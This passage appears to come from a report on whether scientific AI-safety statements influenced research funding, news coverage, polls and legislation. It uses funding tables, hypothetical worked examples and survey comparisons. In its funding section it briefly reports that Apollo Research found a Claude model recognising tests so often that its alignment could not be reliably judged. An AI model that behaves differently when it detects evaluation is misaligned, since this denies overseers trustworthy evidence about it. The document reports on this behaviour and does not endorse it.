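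She then compares the topics of the calls with the statement's priorities and estimates what funding would have been on the existing trend. Suppose a programme spent 8, 10 and 12 million dollars in the three years before a statement and 15 million in the year after. The trend would have taken it to 14 million, so only 1 million of the 3 million increase needs another explanation. Finally, she compares the total with all spending on AI, because a safety budget can grow every year while its share of that spending falls.

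### What the Singapore Consensus asked for

More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025. The meeting led to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which Singapore's AI Safety Institute (2025) dates to 8 May. It sorts research problems into three areas. Risk assessment includes tests for dangerous abilities and secure facilities where outsiders can audit a model without exposing the developer's secrets. Development means specifying what a system should do, building it and verifying that it does so. Control means monitoring a system after release and intervening when something goes wrong. Song, Xue and colleagues argued that rivals could share the parts of this work that offer little competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information.

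After a second meeting in May 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) added societal resilience to the research priorities, meaning preparing society for misuse and failures that prevention misses. It also sorted the priorities by policy subject to guide research funding.

| Subject | Some of the priorities |
|---|---|
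| Cyberattacks | Harder tests of AI's offensive abilities; faster repair of weaknesses in software |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker |
| Models that anyone can download | Ways to remove dangerous knowledge so that nobody can easily train it back in |
| Loss of control | Tests that work even when a model recognises them; checks on AI systems that supervise other AI |
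| Sexual abuse images of children | Shared filters for training data; common standards for detection |

Research funding is a poor measure of influence for the last row, where the authors consider the science comparatively mature and see slow adoption as the problem. They write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A government that took this advice might pass a law and fund no research, so judging by funding would wrongly suggest that the advice had no influence.

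Scientists who list research priorities may also compete for the funding. One priority is using non-agentic AI, which does not pursue goals of its own, as a safer guardrail for AI agents. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit working on this idea, and one of its staff contributed to the 2026 text. A grant on the subject might mean that the Consensus influenced a funder, or only that LawZero wrote a good application.

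### Did funders take up the priorities?

A match is most likely in Singapore, whose government hosted both meetings. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance* (2025) invited proposals on three themes, two of which, "alignment and safety" and "evaluation and trust", fit the Consensus closely. But AI Singapore announced the call on 15 April, 11 days before the scientists met, so the Consensus cannot have prompted it. AI Singapore's *AI Governance Research Grant Call* (2023) had already included safety under the heading of trustworthy AI.

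The Consensus could still have influenced which projects won, because applications opened on 22 May, two weeks after its publication. An analyst would need to check whether applicants cited it or reviewers used its categories. The amounts on offer are weak evidence of its influence. The 2025 call allowed up to S$1.2 million per project, compared with S$1 million in 2024, but the 2024 call had a different subject, and a higher limit per project does not show that total funding grew. Up to S$300,000 of the 2025 limit was for experts in the social sciences and humanities, which left S$900,000 for the technical team.

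The UK's Alignment Project is a better candidate. The UK AI Security Institute launched the £15 million fund on 30 July 2025 to support research on making AI systems act as people intend. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic, the British research agency ARIA and the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences. Staff from the UK institute, ARIA and Schmidt Sciences had all taken part in the Singapore meeting three months earlier, so the claim that the Consensus influenced the fund passes a hoop test.

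The match in topic adds little evidence of influence, however, because Song and colleagues list the UK institute's research agenda among the documents they used to compile their priorities. The institute would probably have funded alignment research without those priorities. For example, an analyst might start with a 20 per cent probability that the Consensus contributed, and judge such a fund 95 per cent likely if it did and 80 per cent likely if it did not. The fund's creation would then raise her estimate only to about 23 per cent. New money followed the Consensus, so the timing fits step 4, but the evidence of a causal link is weak.

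It is hard to isolate the influence of the International AI Safety Report because the Singapore Consensus drew on it for its list of research priorities. For example, in the 2026 Consensus, Bengio and colleagues cite the Safety Report when discussing models that recognise tests, a problem the UN Panel also describes. A funder might also have learned of this problem from Apollo Research, a testing organisation that found so much of this behaviour in one of Anthropic's Claude models that it could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment. To credit the Safety Report, an analyst would need a funding call that cites it or addresses a gap no other source had named.

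The 2026 Consensus contains some evidence against a large effect. Its organisers say they convened the second meeting to drive investment in safety research, so they would have had good reason to mention any programme that resulted from the first. Their executive summary names none, and they write that investment in AI's capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts.

### What governments had already committed

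Most of the founding money for the national institutes came before the statements of 2025 and 2026.

| Government | Sum announced | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre, later its AI safety institute | 2022 |
| United Kingdom | £100 million for a taskforce that became its AI safety institute | April 2023 |
| United States | Up to $10 million for its AI safety institute | March 2024 |
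| Canada | C$50 million over five years for an AI safety institute | April 2024 |
| United Kingdom | £15 million for the Alignment Project | July 2025 |
| European Union | About €9 million for outside help in assessing risks from general-purpose models | July 2025 |

These sums cover different periods and pay for different things, so adding them would be meaningless. Canada's comes to C$10 million a year. Only the last two could be responses to the 2025 texts, but the European Commission needed its contractors to enforce the AI Act, which legislators had passed in 2024.

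British ministers announced the taskforce in March 2023, before the open letter calling for a pause later that month, so the letter did not prompt its creation. They announced the £100 million in funding a month after the letter. The letter may have made them put more emphasis on safety.

In May 2025 the US administration proposed cutting about $325 million from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent agency of the American centre, although only Congress can set the budget. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that former Trump officials founded, asked Congress in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (2026) to increase the centre's funding and give it a basis in law to protect it from political turnover. It argued that the centre should carry out the administration's AI priorities. If the Republican-led Congress had then raised the centre's budget,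 this request from the president's allies would have been a more likely cause than a scientific report.

Chinese involvement is easier to document than Chinese spending. Contributors to the 2026 Consensus came from Shanghai AI Lab, Tsinghua University and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. Their participation is step 1 evidence. A funding call from a Chinese state agency that adopted the Consensus's less common priorities, such as checks on AI supervisors, would be much stronger evidence.

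All these sums are tiny beside private investment. Bengio and colleagues expect AI investment in 2026 to exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies, or several hundred billion dollars. If the total is about $500 billion, the Alignment Project's £15 million (roughly $20 million) equals 4 cents for every $1,000 invested. This comparison leaves out other funds and companies' own safety research, but even a fund ten times as large would equal only 40 cents.

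### Telling new money from old

The following example is hypothetical. Three months after a scientists' statement, a ministry announces £60 million for AI safety research over four years.

| Item | £ million over four years |
|---|---|
| Announced total | 60 |
| Existing grants under a new name | −24 |
| Increase already in the previous budget | −12 |
| A company's cloud computing credits, at list price | −8 |
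| New public money | 16 |

The ministry has added £4 million a year, about 27 per cent of the headline figure. If £10 million of the new money goes to topics it already funded, the statement can have led it to spend at most £6 million on new topics. The statement might also have helped to secure the other £10 million, but evidence for that would have to come from budget papers or interviews.

The £24 million needs a closer look before the analyst dismisses it. The ministry may only have changed the grants' title, but if it replaced work on image recognition with tests of deceptive behaviour, it changed what researchers study without spending more, and the statement might be the reason. Comparing project descriptions from before and after would show which it did, but keyword searches would not. AI Singapore's calls, for example, included "alignment" as a theme in 2025 but put safety under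 trustworthiness in 2023, so searching for "alignment" would exaggerate the change.

### Who pays for the UN Panel

The General Assembly created the UN Panel without setting aside new money for it. Resolution 79/325 asked the Secretary-General to support the Panel and the Global Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged states and other stakeholders to make voluntary contributions and disclose them (CADE, *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*). The July 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) had listed companies, financial institutions and foundations among the possible donors, and the resolution's phrase "other stakeholders" does not exclude them. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) confirms that the Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget either.

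Panel members are unpaid, according to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*. The UN's digital technology office, its telecommunications agency and UNESCO provide the secretariat. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, a journalist asked how an organisation running out of cash could support the Panel. Guterres replied that a purpose of global interest would attract funding and that states were obliged to pay their dues.

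Spain has given the most visible help. In May 2025, three months before the Panel existed, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) announced a voluntary contribution of €3 million for a division in Valencia that would research AI governance. The division would belong to the UN's digital technology office, which also coordinates the Panel's secretariat. The minister presented the contribution as one of his government's achievements in AI. In April 2026 the Panel held its first in-person meeting in the Spanish parliament, where Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez (2026) welcomed its members. Spain had also helped steer the founding resolution, so its support reflects commitment to the process rather than a response to the Panel's findings.

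The Panel's output depends on voluntary funding from states. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (19 June 2026), Bengio calls the Madrid meeting crucial to the report and asks states to keep funding such gatherings. Most members were attending two or three meetings a week. Bengio says the first report could not be comprehensive, which he attributes to the short timetable rather than a lack of money.

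Donors have no formal say over what the Panel writes. The United Nations' *FAQ* states that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, that the UN does not review or approve the findings, and that members must disclose their interests. Donors could still influence the Panel indirectly, for example by paying for a meeting or brief on one subject when nobody pays for another. Unpaid posts also favour experts whose employers let them spend working hours on the Panel, and some of those employers are AI companies. At the June briefing, the EU's delegate asked how the Panel manages such conflicts of interest. States and other donors are supposed to disclose their contributions, so outsiders can compare the donors with the subjects of the Panel's briefs.

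Even a famous scientific body can struggle to raise voluntary contributions. The IPCC's trust fund received 3.8 million Swiss francs in 2025 and spent 6.9 million (IPCC, 2026). Its balance fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million francs, and at that rate it would be empty in less than five years. Governments have let the IPCC's income decline even though they approve its summaries line by line, so their praise for the UN Panel is a poor guide to whether they will fund it. Repeat contributions from several states would be better evidence that they value the UN Panel's work.

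The UN's largest request for AI money is for a Global Fund on AI, which would not pay for safety research. Guterres wants $3 billion for the fund to help developing countries obtain skills, data and affordable computing power, according to his speech in Daily Tribune (2026). Before the Panel had any members, he had already set out voluntary ways to finance it in a 2025 report, which Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* describes. If governments contribute after reading the Panel's findings on unequal access to AI, the findings may have influenced their decision, but the proposal came first.

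## Media coverage and public opinion

A warning from scientists can influence a government whose officials never read it. Journalists report the warning, some of their readers start to worry, and politicians respond to those voters. Measuring this influence requires separate evidence for each step, because a warning can stay in the news without changing anyone's mind, and voters who agree with scientists about AI may still choose a candidate for other reasons.

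### Counting coverage

Researchers usually measure coverage with news archives. GDELT monitors online news worldwide and returns the addresses and dates of articles that contain a keyword. Media Cloud keeps lists of news outlets by country, which analysts use to exclude press releases and company blogs. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used both in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They found about 1.2 million English-language articles on AI from January 2022 to October 2024, of which 235,636 came from national outlets. They then dropped outlets without a usable rating of political leaning and tried to download the remaining articles, but paywalls and dead links blocked most of them. The final sample of 42,853 articles, 3.5 per cent of the first total, under-represents subscription newspapers, which many officials read.

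Raw article counts are hard to interpret because AI coverage also grows when companies release models or report accidents. Analysts should therefore compare the share of AI articles that mention the statement's subject with the share in the weeks before the statement. In the following hypothetical example, 3 per cent of AI articles normally mention superintelligence, and scientists publish a letter about it at the start of week 1.

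| Week | AI articles | Articles mentioning superintelligence | Share | Expected without the letter | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24,000 | 1,680 | 7.0% | 720 | 960 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 880 | 4.0% | 660 | 220 |
| 3 | 21,000 | 672 | 3.2% | 630 | 42 |

A raw count would attribute 3,232 articles to the letter, but only 1,222 of these were above the number expected without it. Nearly four-fifths of this excess came in the first week. The excess fell by 77 per cent from the first week to the second, which means it halved about every three days if the decline was steady.

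In its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence, reported more than 15,000 signatures on launch day, 22 October 2025. It named the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, *The Guardian* and *The Washington Post* as outlets that covered the Statement, but gave no count of the coverage. The list is good evidence that journalists noticed the Statement (step 1), but it does not show how much coverage of the subject rose or how long the rise lasted. Signature totals cannot show waning attention either, because they only go up.

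The same story can also appear many times. Fortune's launch-day article, O'Brien (2025), *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, came from the Associated Press, whose stories many outlets reprint. Analysts should count such a story once when measuring how many newsrooms took an interest, and count every copy when measuring how many readers saw it.

Much of the attention went to the signatories. Transformer also named celebrities in its headline, *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. Famous names probably brought the Statement more readers, but someone who remembers only that Prince Harry signed a letter about AI has learned little about what scientists think.

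Journalists can also make a scientific finding sound stronger than it is. *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times about the UN Panel's July 2026 report, opens with Yoshua Bengio's warning that there are no guarantees against catastrophic harm from AI, but attributes it to the whole Panel. Tests of whether the report influenced public opinion therefore partly measure the effect of the press release.

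The White House's new name for AI, "super intelligence", distorts keyword searches of news archives from late September 2026, as it does searches of federal documents.

### Which AI risks make the news

In 2025, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos published two studies of the AI risks that news outlets report. Both cover articles from before the first full International AI Safety Report, so they give a baseline for the statements of 2025 and 2026. In the larger study, which covers 27 countries, 16,312 articles reported some harm from AI. Existential risks, such as human extinction or loss of control, appeared in 7.24 per cent of these, or under 3 per cent of all the AI articles in the sample. Economic harms, deception and other risks to society appeared in about half of the 16,312.

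*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares six countries. Its percentages are shares of the articles that reported a harm, and one article can fall into several categories.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
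| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |

Analysts comparing countries need a separate baseline for each one. A rise in British articles on AI misuse after a safety report, for example, could reflect the British press's long-standing interest in the subject rather than the report's influence.

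Coverage also varied with outlets' political leaning. In the 27-country study, outlets rated as right-biased covered existential risks in 9.1 per cent of these articles, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-biased outlets. GPT-4o sorted the harms in both studies, and in the 27-country study it matched the human coders only moderately well, so a gap of about two points needs caution. But Allaham and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they read American articles on AI safety. Right-biased outlets wrote about extinction and the loss of control over civilisation, while left-biased ones wrote about chatbots whose guardrails break easily.

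The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the Statement's signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including public figures from the left and the right. Coverage on Fox could reflect that breadth. However, conservative outlets were already writing about existential risk before 2025, so they may have covered the Statement because it suited their readers.

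### Expert agreement and public belief

The best-known theory of how scientific consensus affects public opinion is the gateway belief model, which Sander van der Linden and colleagues developed for climate change. In this model, learning that nearly all experts agree raises people's estimate of that agreement. The higher estimate makes them more likely to believe the problem is real and to worry about it, which increases their support for action.

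Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues tested the gateway belief model in *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015) and repeated the test on a larger sample in *The gateway belief model* (2019). Van Stekelenburg and colleagues pooled experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccines in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* (2022). Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues extended the research beyond the United States in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024). Effects marked *d* or *g* are differences between group means, measured in standard deviations.

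| Study | Sample | Estimate of expert agreement | Own belief | Support for action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Linden and colleagues, 2015 | 1,104 Americans | Up about 13 percentage points | Small rise, disputed | Small rise, disputed |
| Van der Linden and colleagues, 2019 | 6,301 Americans | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2022 | 43 experiments | *g* = 0.55 | *g* = 0.12 | Not pooled here |
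| Večkalov and colleagues, 2024 | 10,527 people in 27 countries | *d* = 0.47 | *d* = 0.06 to 0.10 | No direct effect |

The message reliably changes what people think experts believe, but it has much less effect on their own beliefs. Its effect on perceived expert opinion was 0.47, which means the average person who saw the message would rank at about the 68th percentile of those who did not. Its effect on personal beliefs was 0.06, which corresponds to about the 52nd percentile. Dan Kahan reanalysed the 2015 data and argued that the message made no meaningful difference to personal beliefs or support for action compared with the control group. The 2019 experiment answered part of his criticism, but the 27-country test again found no direct effect on support for action.

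Effects this small would not show up in national polls. Suppose one adult in five hears about an AI statement and each changes as much as participants in the 27-country test did, by 0.06 standard deviations. The population average would then move by 0.012 standard deviations, or about half a percentage point on a question that divides people evenly. A pollster would need more than 150,000 respondents both before and after the statement to have a good chance of detecting this. A flat poll is therefore weak evidence that a statement changed nobody's mind, but better evidence that it did not cause a large shift.

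Climate messages also have an advantage over AI messages because climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3 per cent of the researchers it surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry. This does not contradict the Statement's signatories, since people can take a danger seriously without ranking it first. However, a signature count shows how many people agree but not how many experts saw the text and declined to sign, so it gives the public much less information about consensus than "97 per cent of climate scientists" does.

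Visible disagreement among scientists may cancel some of a consensus statement's effect on public opinion. In a survey experiment on environmental policy, Aklin and Urpelainen (2014, *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*) found that even a small minority of dissenting scientists reduced public support. Derek Koehler (2016, *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?*) found that quoting one expert from each side made readers less able to judge how much experts agreed, even when they also saw the number of experts on each side. AI coverage often pairs a worried scientist with a sceptical one, but AI scientists do disagree, so readers who come away unsure may have understood expert opinion correctly.

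### Experiments with AI warnings

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses, as some critics of the 2023 letters had argued. Their study, the largest of the AI experiments considered here, consisted of three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. All participants were in the United States except for 1,500 British participants in the second experiment. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except for a control group that saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper's style so that only the content differed.

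The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent fall in concern about immediate harms. The second study gave the critics some support, because participants who saw extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested, and it did not recur in the larger third study. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

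These results apply to individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, notes that the results leave open whether extinction warnings distract institutions, for example by diverting funding or regulators' attention. The co-chairs' summary of the Global Dialogue showed little sign of such distraction at the UN in 2026. It put inequality and child protection ahead of loss of control.

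The experiments also do not show that warnings increase support for regulation. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI policy in their second study, but their published results focus on how people rated the risks. Participants read headlines, not statements by named experts, so the experiments test the effect of news coverage on beliefs more than the effect of scientific agreement. A closer test would show some participants an expert's warning and others an AI article that does not mention the danger. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a study with this design, in which participants read one of three warnings or a baseline *Wired* article, but they were AI experts, not members of the public.

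Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), a team from advocacy and campaign organisations, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction messages have not produced lasting public engagement and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Campaign organisations want to know what mobilises people, and a message can do that without conveying what scientists agree on. If the team is right, the messages most likely to create public pressure are about subjects that the strongest scientific warnings mention least.

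### Polls before and after the warnings

The most useful polls repeat a question, as Quinnipiac University has done by asking Americans several times whether AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives. In April 2025, 44 per cent expected more harm and 38 per cent more good, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). On 30 September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 53 and 34 per cent. Sampling error could explain a change of two or three points between polls of ordinary size, but hardly the nine-point rise in the share expecting more harm.

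Quinnipiac described the September result as little changed from its March poll, so most of the rise came before 30 March 2026. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the Statement on Superintelligence and the second International AI Safety Report appeared during that rise and could have contributed to it. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 and the letter Pacing the Frontier came later and had little visible effect on this question.

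The rise could have other causes. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it worsened, and that seven in ten expected it to cut jobs. People who use a chatbot at work and fear for their jobs could have become pessimistic without the Statement. Two polls eleven months apart also cannot show when opinion changed between them. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) is a better starting point for testing the Statement's effect, because its survey of 2,519 adults ran from 7 to 16 October 2025 and ended six days before the launch. Respondents had mixed views about AI. Asking the same questions a few weeks later would have narrowed the window to a month.

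Answers to other survey questions may have changed after the summer. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious in a poll taken on 18 to 21 September. People could well have grown more worried about AI's risks to society without changing their view of how it affects their daily lives. But any increase in concern may be hard to attribute to the scientists' July letter, which was nearly two months old, because the poll also came after the incidents and about a week after Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace.

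Combining polls that worded a question differently is a mistake. These four asked Americans about extinction or human survival. The last comes from an ABC News story in The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

| Poll | What the respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, March 2025 | Concerned that AI could end the human race | 37% |
| Future of Life Institute, September and October 2025 | Possible extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 66% |
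| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |

The differences between these figures probably come more from wording than from changes in opinion, since people can be somewhat concerned about a danger that they do not think is a high risk. On a chart, the figures would suggest that fear nearly doubled and then collapsed within weeks.

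All of these polls are American, so even a perfect series of them would not show whether the UN Panel's report influenced opinion in the countries that the UN process was meant to include.

### The poll released with the Statement

The Future of Life Institute published its own poll on 19 October 2025, three days before it launched the Statement. Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October (Future of Life Institute, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The Statement therefore could not have affected the answers, although the organisers used them to promote it.

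Before answering questions about superhuman AI, respondents read a description of it. The description said that such systems could outmanoeuvre human organisations, that many AI researchers think such systems could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits. Respondents then rated possible benefits and risks, including extinction. If the pollsters asked the questions in the order the report presents them, respondents had considered extinction as a reason against development before they gave their overall position.

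Among respondents who work in AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, so at least some must have backed both, even though the two policies contradict each other. Respondents rated each approach separately, and people often agree with whatever a pollster proposes, so the poll's 73 per cent support for slow, heavily regulated development probably overstates how firmly people hold that view.

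The sponsor's summaries then simplified the results.

| Claim | What respondents chose |
|---|---|
| 64 per cent think superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe | About 34 per cent chose to wait for proof of safety; 30 per cent chose never to develop it |
| "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" | 5 per cent wanted development as quickly as possible; the other 95 include about 11 per cent content with normal business processes, and others who were undecided |

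Both claims come from the Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, and the second is a quotation from the institute's president, Max Tegmark. The survey report grouped people by whether they were "bought in" to AI development, and the Statement demands "strong public buy-in", so the poll seems to have measured the condition the campaign had set.

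Independent pollsters found the same mood but less support for stopping. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. In the sponsor's poll, 64 per cent supported an immediate pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, found that very few wanted to stop AI completely and that most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. Part of the gap comes from the question format, because people who can choose "slow down" have less reason to choose "stop".

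A University of Maryland survey on autonomous weapons used a more demanding method, asking respondents to judge arguments for and against a treaty before giving their view. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the opposing arguments convincing, and between 74 and 81 per cent found the supporting ones convincing. Afterwards, 74 per cent wanted the United States to work towards a ban. Support that remains after people hear good counterarguments is more likely to last through a political campaign.

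Opponents of regulation also attack polls. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, called an AI survey by Blue Rose Research "a campaign tool wearing a white lab coat" and argued that the survey should have focused on help for workers who lose their jobs. ITIF has its own position to defend, so the safest course is to read the questionnaire and compare the result with polls whose sponsors have no stake in the answer.

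### From opinion to votes and laws

There is good evidence that politicians can respond to polls. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, gave a randomly chosen half of New Mexico's state legislators survey results from their own districts on a state spending proposal facing an imminent vote. Those legislators became more likely to vote as their constituents wished. However, national polls on AI seldom cover a proposal that is about to go to a vote or report results for each legislator's district.

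Voters also rarely choose a candidate because of AI. When pollsters ask Americans to name the country's most important problem, AI usually comes far behind the economy and the cost of living. About eight in ten think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press story on the same survey. But respondents give up nothing by calling a goal important, so a politician can't tell from their agreement with a single statement whether they would change their vote.

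The clearest test of public pressure was a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The House passed it on 22 May as part of a budget bill. A week later, Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported that voters in both parties opposed the ban, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The poll came early enough to have influenced the vote, but Republican governors and a large group of state attorneys general had also objected, because the ban would have taken power from the states.

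Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a consumer advocacy group's compilation of polls, includes a survey in which 81 per cent of likely voters agreed that Congress should not prevent states from protecting children's safety and privacy, among other things. Scientists' warnings had little part in that survey, and more people will oppose a ban on state laws when asked about children than when asked about catastrophic risk. Public Citizen compiled the memo in April 2026 because advocates were still fighting federal attempts to override state laws, so even a lopsided Senate vote with public support had not settled the matter.

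Data centres become election issues more readily than loss of control over AI, partly because residents can much more easily blame a local official for a data centre near their homes. The Associated Press reported that data centres had become prominent in major races before the 2026 midterms, and about two-thirds of Americans in the ABC News poll opposed building new ones. A candidate who promised to restrict data centres was responding to public opinion about AI, but probably not to the scientists.

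AI safety probably did not decide the Democrats' victory in November. In the AP-NORC survey, 64 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, including about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Voters who think AI is moving too fast have little reason to switch parties over it if they expect neither to handle it better.

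President Trump's record also shows that public pressure was weak. Sixty-seven per cent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and 86 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, yet he opposed a mandatory slowdown. The voluntary White House accord of 29 September does include outside auditors, which voters would presumably welcome. But responses to Quinnipiac's main question about AI had hardly changed since March, so public opinion does little to explain why the policy appeared in September.

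An analyst looking for pressure from voters should start with campaign promises that have known dates. For example, a candidate might have no position on AI audits before a statement appears, then promise them in a district where polls show strong support, and sponsor a bill after winning. A campaign memo citing both the poll and the statement would connect the statement, public opinion and the candidate's promise.
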